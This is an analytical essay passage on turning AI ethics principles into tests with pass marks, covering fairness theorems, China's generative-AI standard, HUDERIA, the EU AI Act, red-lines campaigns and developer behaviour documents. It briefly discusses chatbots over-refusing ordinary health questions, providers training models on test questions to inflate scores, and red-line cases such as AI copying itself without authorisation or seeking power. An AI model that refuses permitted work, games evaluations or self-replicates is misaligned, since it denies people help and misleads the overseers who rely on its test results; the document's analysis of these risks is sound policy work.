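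## Turning a principle into a test with a pass mark

A health ministry that agrees to count harmful refusals still has to decide how many a chatbot may make before it fails. The principle that AI should be safe doesn't contain that number. To judge a system by this principle, officials have to choose a criterion, an indicator, a way to measure it, a pass mark and someone to decide whether the system passes.

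### From "safe" to a number

The table follows one possible route for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

| Step | A possible choice | The judgement it adds | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | The chatbot should be safe | Safety matters | Almost any developer can say its chatbot complies |
| Criterion | People with an emergency learn that they need urgent care | Missed emergencies matter most | It ignores false alarms |
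| Indicator | The share of test users with an emergency who decide to go to hospital | A decision in a test can stand for a decision at home | Developers raise the figure without making patients safer |
| Measurement | 1,000 volunteers act out written cases | These people and cases are typical enough | Volunteers describe symptoms more calmly than frightened patients do |
| Pass mark | 95% | One missed emergency in 20 is tolerable | Officials choose it after seeing the results |
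| Decider | The health ministry | The ministry is competent and impartial | In practice, the ministry relies on the developer's own tests |

The criterion is the weakest part of this test, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would score close to 100%. If 1,000 people asked it about headaches and 10 had an emergency, 990 would go to hospital unnecessarily. Where doctors are scarce, those visits would delay other patients' care. The ministry could also require the chatbot to send no more than 10% of people without an emergency to hospital. That would cut unnecessary visits to at most 99, but there could still be about ten for every emergency the chatbot caught. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many patients the hospital can see.

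A pass mark also depends on how much worse people consider one kind of mistake than another. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to identify a defendant who will reoffend is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly classing someone as high risk. A court that accepted the lowest estimate and wanted to minimise the total harm from both mistakes would class defendants as high risk once their chance of reoffending passed about 28%. A court that accepted a ratio of 15 would do so at about 6%. Even if the two courts used the same software and agreed on every defendant's chance of reoffending, they would class defendants between those two thresholds differently.

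If officials see the results before they set the pass mark, they can choose one that a favoured system already meets. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes that developers fix measurable limits in advance for every stage from collecting data to monitoring the released system. Software would check the limits automatically and could block or reverse a release. The limits would cover performance, safety, legal compliance, carbon emissions and water use. Catapang also specifies in advance what would count as success for the scheme itself, but has not yet shown that it works.

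### The lake and the label

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) organises these choices into four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. VDE, a German engineering association, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group, which also included philosophers and social scientists. An observable is the level a system reaches on an indicator. For example, one of the group's indicators for transparency is who can get information about a system's data and model, and its observables range from "everyone" to "nobody".

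Like Mittelstadt, the group holds that each step from principle to test requires a new value judgement. Its example is a lake whose users all want good water. People who drink from the lake want little phosphate in it, but those who fish there would prefer more, for the sake of the fish. They can all accept the same phosphate reading and still disagree about whether it is good.

For consumers, the group proposes a label like the one for a refrigerator's energy efficiency, with a grade from A to G for each of six values. Many observables have to be combined into each grade. One way is to average them, as schools do when a B in one test makes up for a D in another. Another is to set minimum requirements, as for water quality, where a good salt level does not make up for a bad phosphate level. The group recommends minimum requirements because it considers every indicator necessary. For instance,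 checking a system for bias achieves nothing if the company does not act on the results. But minimum requirements give a company little reason to improve one indicator while another keeps its grade low, so the group suggests adding a plus sign to the grade to reward such improvements.

Whether a pass mark applies to the overall average or to each layer can change which systems pass. He and colleagues turned their 12 categories of concern into 266 test cases, 90 of them for text, and ran the text cases on six models that newer ones have since overtaken. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 10. If a regulator set a pass mark of 7, five of the six models would pass on their overall average, but only three would also reach 7 on each of the three layers. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 7.34 but scored 6.46 on values that vary between societies, and Grok 4.1 averaged 7.07 but scored 5.87 on fairness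 and integrity.

He and colleagues also put each test case to a model three times and averaged the scores, which evens out chance differences between answers. But a model that scored 10 on two answers and 1 on the third would still average 7. For a question about suicide, a regulator might reasonably look at the worst answer instead.

The AI Ethics Impact Group's label grades a system but doesn't establish whether anyone should use it. To judge that, the group places each use on a chart according to how much harm it could do and how much people depend on the decision. The same recommendation software could choose clothing advertisements or decide who gets access to a medicine, and the second use would need much better grades. The chart has five classes, from uses that need no ethical assessment to uses where nobody should automate the decision. The group leaves regulators to set the pass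 mark by deciding which grades each class requires.

### Two groups of applicants

Fairness is a good test of whether a principle can settle these choices, because researchers can write the rival criteria as equations. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen 100 applicants from each of two groups. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20. In both groups, the system accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

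| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Qualified applicants accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10 | 16 |
| Total accepted | 50 | 32 |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The system could be called fair because it accepts the same share of qualified applicants from each group, and the same share of unqualified applicants. But it accepts half of group A and less than a third of group B. Shortlisted applicants from group B are also less likely to be qualified, so an employer who knew these figures would have a reason to trust those from group A more.

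The reliability of the selections depends on three quantities. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of its qualified people whom the system accepts, and f the share of its unqualified people whom it accepts, then the share of accepted people who are qualified, v, is:

v = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

For group A this gives 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. For group B it gives 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. The system makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but group B has more unqualified people for it to accept by mistake.

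Chouldechova writes the same relationship the other way round:

f = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × t

The employer can use this version to find out what equal reliability would require. To raise v to 80% in group B while still accepting 80% of its qualified people, the system would have to accept only 5% of its unqualified people. It would then select 16 qualified and 4 unqualified applicants. Both shortlists would be equally reliable, but an unqualified person in group A would be four times as likely to be selected as one in group B. If the employer kept f at 20%, the system could reach the same v only by accepting 320% of group B's qualified applicants, which is impossible.

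Equal selection rates would create a different problem. If the employer took 50 people from each group, at least 30 of those from group B would be unqualified. If it took 20 from each, it would turn away at least 30 qualified people from group A.

### What the theorems rule out

Chouldechova proved that this conflict extends beyond this example. When two groups have different base rates (here, different shares of qualified people), no system can have both equal error rates and equally reliable selections. The formula allows an exception for a system that never accepts an unqualified person, because f is then zero in both groups.

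Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group whom the system gives a 70% chance of being qualified, 70% are qualified, and likewise for every other score.
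- **Balance for the positive class.** Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts everyone's outcome perfectly or if the groups have the same base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system which nearly meets all three must be close to one of these two cases, so settling for approximate fairness does not avoid the problem. The theorem covers any method of scoring people, whether software or a committee does the scoring.

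Both papers grew out of a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found evidence for both claims. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white ones reoffended, so a tool whose ratings were equally reliable had to have unequal error rates. Raising the threshold for "high risk", which critics said ProPublica had set too low, did not remove the imbalance.

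A standard can set conflicting requirements if its drafters don't check how its criteria fit together. One of the AI Ethics Impact Group's indicators for justice asks whether someone has analysed the training data for bias, and the top answer requires both equal selection rates and equal error rates. But when two groups have equal error rates, the gap in their selection rates is the difference in their base rates multiplied by t − f, where t and f are the rates at which the system accepts qualified and unqualified people. In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. Here the gap disappears only if the system accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, so the employer could earn the top mark by drawing lots. The group calls its tables work in progress and could still fix this mistake, but a company that applied them as written would have an incentive to ignore applicants'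 qualifications.

The instruction to "be fair" therefore does not determine which test to use, though the system's purpose gives some guidance. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates a reasonable aim in hiring or university admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime. She also shows how unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and 40% of the people in one group who would never reoffend receive it, compared with 20% in another. Those people would serve 2.4 months longer on average in the first group than in the second. If the rating instead brought help with finding work, the same errors would do much less harm, and a court might care more about missing people who needed the help.

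All of these tests also take the base rates as given. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as a future arrest, which is only an indicator of crime. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, its recorded base rate will be too high, and a tool can match the records perfectly and still repeat the error. Similarly, an employer who counts only people with a particular degree as qualified may be measuring who could afford to study. Before choosing between fairness tests, assessors should ask how anyone knows that 50 people in one group and 20 in the other are qualified.

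### What official procedures measure

Governments and standards bodies have published several procedures for assessing AI. The most exact is in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard for generative AI services (GB/T 45654-2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which helps governments and companies assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is much more open-ended. The table compares these two with UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, two standards from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and the standards that will support the EU's AI Act.

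| Procedure | What it measures | Pass mark | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 | A model's answers, its training data and the service's safeguards | At least 90% of sampled answers free of 31 listed risks, among other limits | The provider; authorities and outside evaluators can also use it |
| HUDERIA | How serious, widespread, reversible and probable harms are | None fixed | Authorities or the project team |
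| UNESCO Ethical Impact Assessment | A project's likely effects and safeguards, judged by UNESCO's principles | No numerical one | The organisation buying or building the system |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Meeting the standard's requirements | An outside auditor, if the organisation wants a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | How an organisation assesses a system's effects on people and society | None, because it is guidance | The organisation |
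| EU harmonised standards | Whether high-risk systems meet the AI Act's requirements | Providers must set suitable thresholds before testing | Usually the provider; an outside body in some cases |

Only the Chinese standard sets a numerical pass mark for a system's behaviour. The others mostly cover how people manage a system, or leave the pass mark to whoever applies the procedure.

### China's question banks

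The Chinese standard took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but the standard is meant to support the filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some of the companies that apply the test also helped write it.

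The 31 risks fall into five categories: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and failures in services with special safety needs, such as medical information. The main text requires at least 90% of a model's answers to contain none of these risks. An appendix, for reference only, suggests how to test this. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it monthly. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions and have people check the model's answers, then draw at least 1,000 for a check by software. The model must reach 90% in both checks.

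The standard also limits refusals, which the OECD's incident form and the EU's draft guidance largely overlook. The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously seek illegal or "unhealthy" content, and to answer all others. Assessors sample at least 300 questions of each kind. Under the reference method, the model should refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs and history, as well as gender and health, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

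A numerical pass mark still leaves room for luck. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 89% would pass a single test of 1,000 questions about one time in six, and a test of 100 questions more than two times in five. Using a larger sample reduces this error, and so does requiring the model to pass both checks, provided their errors are not the same.

The 90% figure has a more serious weakness, because it is an average over all the risks. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks, but only 20 for each of the other 14, which include endangering someone's physical or mental health. If 20 of the 2,000 questions concerned that danger and a model answered all of them badly, its score would fall by only about one percentage point. A separate minimum score for each serious risk, in line with the AI Ethics Impact Group's advice, would prevent such a model from passing.

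Providers may also train for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again. If a provider used the same questions both times, the model could score well because it had learned the answers, not because it had become safer. Updating the question bank monthly makes this harder. The test also examines the model without its users, and the British study of medical chatbots found that a model that does well on its own may not help the people who use it.

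According to the translators' note to the Chinese standard, the authorities may not be able to fully enforce its stricter parts, because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly. Other governments might still copy the standard's format, including its two kinds of refusal test and its published sample sizes, and replace the list of risks with their own. A regulator in Oslo, for example, is unlikely to want to penalise a chatbot for "harming the national image", but may want to know how often it refuses ordinary questions about health.

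### Procedures that leave the pass mark open

HUDERIA grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute in London. It has four parts. Users first gather information about the system and its surroundings to decide how thorough the rest of the process should be. They may then consult the people the system could affect, assess the harms in more detail, and plan how to prevent or repair them. For each possible harm, they consider how serious it is, how many people it would affect and for how long, whether it is reversible, and how likely it is.

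The guidance doesn't say how to combine these judgements. Suppose two project teams agree that a system for allocating welfare benefits could wrongly leave a family homeless, but that this is very unlikely. One team multiplies a severity of 5 by a probability of 1, gets 5 out of 25, and approves the system. The other team rejects it because they have a rule against any risk of severe and irreversible harm. HUDERIA allows both methods, because it leaves the choice between numbers and qualitative judgement to the authorities or, where applicable, the team responsible for the system.

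HUDERIA is more helpful for choosing a baseline. It suggests comparing an AI system with the methods already in use and looking at the risk that AI adds. This supports the official who compared the medical chatbot with the help a patient could otherwise get. HUDERIA's users also have to ask whether a system is incompatible with human rights, so improving on existing practice would not be enough to justify a system that violated those rights.

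The method has no legal force, even for countries that join the Council of Europe's AI convention. Its publication says the Committee of Ministers approved the more detailed second part, the HUDERIA Model, on 25 February 2026. But the decision of that date, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), says only that the ministers' deputies "took note of" it. Anyone citing the Model as endorsed by European governments should probably use the weaker wording.

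UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, published in 2023, is a questionnaire about a particular AI project, mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems. UNESCO's separate readiness assessment covers a whole country. The questionnaire can reveal that nobody has asked patients what they think of a hospital's planned chatbot. But a hospital and a regulator could read the same answers and disagree about whether to go ahead, because no score settles the matter.

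ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews. An auditor can check whether the organisation meets them and issue a certificate. The certificate shows that a company has a system for finding and handling problems, but a certified company can still release a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also says that the standard assumes abilities that decentralised companies may lack. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how a particular system could affect people, but it sets no requirements for an auditor to certify against.

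The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds that the providers have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. This guards against choosing a pass mark after the test, but it lets two companies with similar products choose different ones. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, could narrow the difference. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the parts of the law it covers.

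The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The extra time will help providers only if the standards are ready well before these dates, because providers need time to redesign and test their products once they know the requirements.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

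Most of these procedures rely on the judgement of whoever applies them. Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that AI developers are poorly placed to exercise that judgement. Many lists of AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics, but he thought those principles work in medicine because of support that AI development lacks. He described four differences between the two fields.

The first difference is whom the professionals serve. Doctors share their patients' aim of restoring their health and have a duty to put patients' interests first. Developers have no comparable duty to users, and they mostly work for companies whose interests can conflict with those of users. If a developer makes a companion chatbot less addictive and this costs the company money, the developer can't cite such a duty to defend the decision.

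Doctors have also learned from their profession's long history what a good doctor does in many situations. When a new hospital doctor wonders what respect for a patient's autonomy requires, colleagues can point to accepted practice on consent. AI developers come from different disciplines and have no single profession or shared code with comparable authority, and they have far fewer precedents to follow when they ask the same question about a chatbot.

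Mittelstadt's third difference is that AI development has no proven equivalent of medicine's ethics committees. The fourth is that developers are less accountable. A negligent doctor can be successfully sued and lose their licence, but AI developers don't need a licence. He concluded that agreement on principles should not reassure anyone that developers will follow them. His proposed remedies included licensing developers of high-risk AI and paying more attention to how organisations make decisions, instead of relying on individual developers' ethics.

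These contrasts describe medicine at its best. Drug companies also have shareholders, and doctors' duties did not prevent the abuses that led to modern research ethics. Medical institutions developed over many decades, often after scandals, so AI's lack of similar institutions in 2019 may show only that the field was young. That is a fair reply to the view that AI principles can never work, but Mittelstadt claimed only that principles alone are not enough. Institutions that may exist in 30 years also cannot help patients whom chatbots harm today.

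A more practical reply is that regulators can treat AI systems more like medicines, without needing developers to resemble doctors. Drug makers have to provide evidence of safety and effectiveness whatever their motives. A test with a pass mark doesn't depend on the developer's conscience either, although someone independent has to check the results. This largely answers the worries about shared aims and professional history, but it makes the other two more pressing, because regulators then need proven tests and the power to act on them.

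Governments have made some progress on accountability since 2019. The AI Act provides for fines, and China has a numerical standard that its authorities can use when companies register their services. Proven methods of assessment are harder to find. HUDERIA and the UNESCO assessment organise people's judgement but do not show that the resulting answers predict which systems will cause harm. A 90% score on a question bank is useful only if the questions resemble what people ask. Following assessed systems after release and comparing the verdicts with what happened would show whether the assessments predict harm.

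### Whether organisations apply principles consistently

From June 2024 to May 2025, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues at Stanford University worked with a multinational company and saw how it applied its own principles. The company had more than 50 largely independent business units in retail, hospitality and other industries. Its charter applied to every unit and included principles such as fairness, privacy and explainability. Each unit had to work out how to comply, and the company was still developing a central way to check compliance.

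The team sent questions to staff, interviewed them and read internal documents, covering nine subjects for each AI system it examined. It found that units interpreted the central guidance in their own ways and struggled to turn the principles into working practices. Practices varied across regions and departments, and responsibility for overseeing risks was inconsistent, even though the company had helped to develop more than half of the units' AI systems centrally.

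A study of one company cannot show how common the problem is. The company asked for the study, its staff co-wrote the paper and helped choose the systems, and it was still revising its definitions of the principles during the work. But a company that invites outsiders to study it is probably more interested in its principles than most, so others may well do worse. The Embassy of Good Science's *Policy brief "AI Ethics from Principles to Practice"* claims more broadly that many organisations struggle to apply ethical principles consistently when they develop and use AI.

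Some of the variation may be reasonable. A hotel's booking assistant and a shop's sales forecast raise different privacy questions, so identical rules could be too strict for one and too lax for the other. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues point out that existing frameworks rarely specify how much variation is acceptable. They propose common minimum standards, a central office that advises the units, and local decisions about how to apply the standards.

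Governments that sign the same principles have much less in common than the units of one company, and no central authority stands above them. But if they at least measured the same few indicators, then when a Kenyan regulator accepted a medical chatbot that a Norwegian one rejected, both could see whether they disagreed about what the chatbot did or about how many mistakes to tolerate.

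## Settling cases where principles conflict

Regulators can measure the same indicators and still disagree about a system that can follow one principle only by neglecting another. The OECD principles contain such a conflict, because under them AI actors should address misinformation that AI amplifies while respecting freedom of expression.

Suppose a councillor voted against a hospital budget because she thought it was too small, and a month later voted for a larger one. Before an election, a volunteer for her opponent asks a chatbot to write a text message telling voters that she "voted against money for our hospital". The statement is true and the message is lawful, but most readers will conclude that she wanted to cut the hospital's funding. The chatbot has information about both votes. The volunteer may want one message for everyone, or 50,000 versions, each tailored to what the campaign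 knows about a particular voter.

### Four methods and their verdicts

In case-by-case balancing, an assessor weighs everything at stake in the case. If the volunteer wants a single public message, the councillor can reply to it, and he could have written it himself in a minute. An assessor would probably let the chatbot write it, perhaps with a warning to him about the second vote. The 50,000 private versions are more worrying, because the councillor can't answer messages she never sees. Balancing takes account of such details, but its results are hard to predict because assessors may weigh the details differently.

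In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), the American philosopher Henry Richardson argued that intuitive balancing is too arbitrary. He proposed that people instead narrow their principles until they fit the case, by adding conditions about who should do what, when, how and why. The narrower principle must still be a version of the original, and people justify it by showing that it makes their principles and judgements more coherent as a whole.

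A committee could narrow "protect information integrity" to "do not help give voters a false impression of how a candidate voted", and "respect freedom of expression" to "help users argue for any lawful political view, however one-sidedly". Under these rules, the chatbot would write a harsh message that mentioned both votes. Other officials could reuse the rules, which is a clear advantage over balancing. But another committee could narrow the first principle to cover only literally false statements, which would make the original message acceptable. Both sets of rules may be coherent, so the committees might still have to choose between them by balancing.

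A fixed order of priority avoids that choice in individual cases. The chatbot writes the message if freedom of expression always comes first, and refuses if information integrity does. Developers can easily predict the result. But the smallest gain for the higher principle then outweighs any loss to the lower one. With integrity first, the chatbot might have to refuse to write a satirical exaggeration that would mislead only a handful of readers. Governments would also have to agree on the order, even though American law, for example, protects political speech more strongly than most European law does.

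Red lines prohibit listed behaviours whatever their benefits. Few proposed lists would cover the single message, so this method leaves it to other rules.

| Method | One public message | 50,000 tailored versions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Probably write it | Probably refuse | Assessors may weigh the same facts differently |
| Specification, as the first committee did it | Write it, but mention both votes | The same | Other committees may narrow the principles differently |
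| Expression always first | Write it | Write them | Serious deception may go unchecked |
| Integrity always first | Refuse | Refuse | Harmless exaggeration may be blocked |
| Red lines | No verdict | Refuse only if they count as mass manipulation | Most cases remain undecided |

### The proportionality test

Courts in many countries use a more structured form of balancing called the proportionality test, which grew out of German law. They apply it to governments' restrictions on rights. Suppose a government passes a law requiring chatbots to refuse requests like the volunteer's. A court would ask these questions in order:

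1. Is the restriction set out in a law that is clear enough for people to follow? A ban on "unhelpful political content" would probably fail here.
2. Does it have a legitimate aim? Protecting voters' ability to make an informed choice would qualify, but protecting councillors from embarrassment would not.
3. Can it help achieve that aim? Refusing a single message achieves little, since the volunteer can write it himself. Refusing 50,000 tailored versions could make more difference.
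4. Is it necessary, or would something less restrictive work as well? If the chatbot could prevent most of the deception by mentioning the second vote, a complete refusal would go too far.
5. Is the benefit important enough to justify the loss of freedom?

A restriction that fails any of these steps is disproportionate, so the court often doesn't have to reach the last and most subjective one.

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy suggested a formula for the last step. In a simplified version that treats the two rights as equally important in general, it is:

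weight = (importance of the protection × reliability of the evidence for it) ÷ (seriousness of the restriction × reliability of the evidence for it)

Alexy scored importance and seriousness as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. He scored reliability as 1 for certain, ½ for plausible and ¼ for "not evidently false". Suppose a judge rates the protection of voters as serious but the evidence for it as only plausible, and the restriction on speech as moderate and certain. The result is (4 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1) = 1, a tie, which Alexy would leave to the legislature. If the evidence for protecting voters were certain, the result would be 2 and the law would stand. If it were only "not evidently false", the result would be ½ and the law would fail. The scores are judgements, so the formula doesn't make the decision objective, but these judges can use it to see that they disagree about how well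 AI-written messages deceive people, which researchers can study.

The test takes time and evidence, but a chatbot has to answer the volunteer within seconds. The test is therefore better suited to checking a general rule before a developer or government adopts it than to judging each request. Companies also do not restrict rights in the way states do. If a chatbot refuses to write a message, the user can still write and publish it, although refusals could matter more if every major chatbot followed the same rule.

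### The campaign for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the best-known attempt to get governments to agree on prohibitions. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched it on 22 September 2025, and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations that day. The launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 individual and 70 organisational signatories. By July 2026, more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations had signed.

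The signatories asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers left the exact wording to talks between scientists and diplomats. They offered two kinds of examples, but the signatories did not endorse a list. Some examples concern how people use AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern what a system does, such as copying itself without human authorisation.

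Leaving out the list made the call easier to sign, for the same reasons that loose wording helps the OECD principles. It also means the signatures show support for having prohibitions in general, but not for any particular one. A signatory who wants to ban autonomous weapons may not want to ban highly persuasive chatbots.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the idea some support when he opened the Global Dialogue on 6 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he named red lines as one of four priorities, but he did not mention the campaign or propose a list. He described the lines in terms of human rights, saying that AI should never "strip away dignity or entrench discrimination" and that humans should make every high-stakes decision in justice, health care and policing. These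 are closer to principles than to prohibitions an inspector could check. His most specific proposal, which came under the separate priority of safety, was a pledge for companies that included never letting their AI generate sexual images of children.

### What governments have agreed so far

The campaign had suggested that governments endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and define more at the Global Dialogue in July. The New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments. Before the Dialogue, GPD (2026), a digital rights group, asked the Dialogue's chairs to include red lines in the official outcome. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the chairs saw views converging, which include the protection of human rights and children but not red lines.

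In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification of AI safety. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he directed the request partly at countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains. These countries could do the most to enforce a prohibition because they have power over the developers or their equipment.

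Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. The end of that year would fall almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, and repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

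Governments have moved furthest on autonomous weapons. On 21 November they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026).

By 5 December 2026, governments had not reached the general agreement the campaign wanted, and they are very unlikely to do so by the end of the month. Some narrower prohibitions exist. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses, including social scoring and subliminal manipulation, and the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The campaign can fairly cite these as evidence that governments can agree on red lines, though both came before its launch.

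### Whether prohibitions are easier to agree on

Supporters argue that governments with very different values still want to avoid the same disasters. A country can oppose AI that helps terrorists make a biological weapon without sharing its rival's view of a good society. The campaign reports that six risks came up independently at all its workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But the campaign organised the workshops itself and probably attracted people who already supported red lines, so this is only modest evidence of worldwide agreement.

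One of these workshops, held in London in December 2025, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. They discussed all six risks and also suggested red lines on critical infrastructure and human rights. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) says the proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

Another advantage of prohibitions is that they seldom conflict with one another, because a system that refuses to act can usually obey all of them at once. Duties to act often conflict. For example, the pledge that Guterres proposed would require companies to detect and report sexual images of children, which could mean monitoring private conversations. A ban on producing such images does not create this conflict with privacy.

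The campaign's historical examples had mixed results. The Chemical Weapons Convention set up a body that has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention is at least as clear in its prohibition, but it has no comparable inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. Governments can therefore agree on a red line long before they can verify that others respect it. AI may be harder to inspect than either kind of weapon, because a developer can copy a model in minutes and a model's dangerous abilities may not show up in a test.

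### Borderline cases and proof

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, suggests that officials define a prohibition by first describing behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area in between. This should work fairly well for a system that copies itself without permission, because a copy either exists or doesn't. The method is harder to apply to "power-seeking", because a system might ask for more computing power in order to take over a company's network or because its user wants a weather forecast sooner.

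Some of the post's examples would prohibit too much. Under one, an AI agent must never monitor public streets for security, even if a user instructs it to. A homeowner whose doorbell camera recognises someone stealing parcels from the pavement could be breaking that rule. Narrowing the rule to cover only police or large camera networks would be sensible, but governments would have to specify each condition and argue over it.

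The 50,000 messages to voters are also a borderline case. One of the campaign's examples would ban systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. If the chatbot is no more persuasive than a good speechwriter, this ban would not cover the messages, however many voters they mislead. The experts in London could not agree on what counts as "material" manipulation, and several worried that demands for measurable evidence would delay action until the harm was done. They suggested studies that compare what people can do alone with what they can do with AI. Such a study could measure how far the messages change voters' minds, but someone would still have to decide how much change is too much.

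The workshop participants also noted that any limit on AI self-improvement would be a somewhat arbitrary point on a continuous scale, because developers already use AI to help build better AI. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and still save lives, so this objection isn't decisive. A more serious problem is that a government might exempt its own military or national laboratories in the name of national security.

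Supporters of red lines want developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross them. Scientists from China and the West took this position in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* and would accept thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The post on the OECD website concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot meet this demand, because nobody fully understands how the models work and users keep finding ways around their safeguards.

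Ordinary testing can't easily fill this gap. If testers send a model n randomly chosen requests and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million tests with no violations. Even that would not be enough, because attackers search for requests that cause violations instead of choosing requests at random.

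Governments would then have to keep many useful models off the market or accept weaker evidence. The post argues for strictness by comparing AI to nuclear power stations, whose operators must show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely. Such strictness seems reasonable for biological weapons, where one failure could kill millions, but it would be excessive for a chatbot that occasionally pretends to be human. A workable list would therefore be short and would not include the volunteer's message.

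### How developers settle conflicts

Developers can't wait for governments to settle these conflicts, because their models already receive requests that raise them. Some developers publish behaviour documents, which set out how their models should respond. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are among the most detailed, and both combine several of the methods. The companies revise them often, so citations should include the date.

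| | OpenAI's Model Spec, late 2025 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of priority | OpenAI's fixed rules, then system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and default guidelines | Broad safety, broad ethics, Anthropic's guidelines, then helpfulness |
| How strict the order is | A higher level overrides a lower one | Higher priorities usually prevail, but the model should weigh them all |
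| How it treats possible harm | Bans some content, restricts some, and allows other sensitive content in suitable contexts | Weighs factors such as probability, severity, reversibility, the number of people affected, consent and vulnerability |
| What is never allowed | Includes sexual content involving minors and help with weapons of mass destruction | Seven "hard constraints", including serious help with mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure |

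OpenAI mainly ranks whose instructions the model should follow, while Anthropic ranks kinds of reasons. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's model can change many of the model's defaults but not its fixed rules. If two fixed rules conflict, the model should do nothing. Anthropic puts "broad safety" above ethics, and by this it mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. It does so because training might give a model mistaken values without anyone noticing, and people would then need to be able to correct it.

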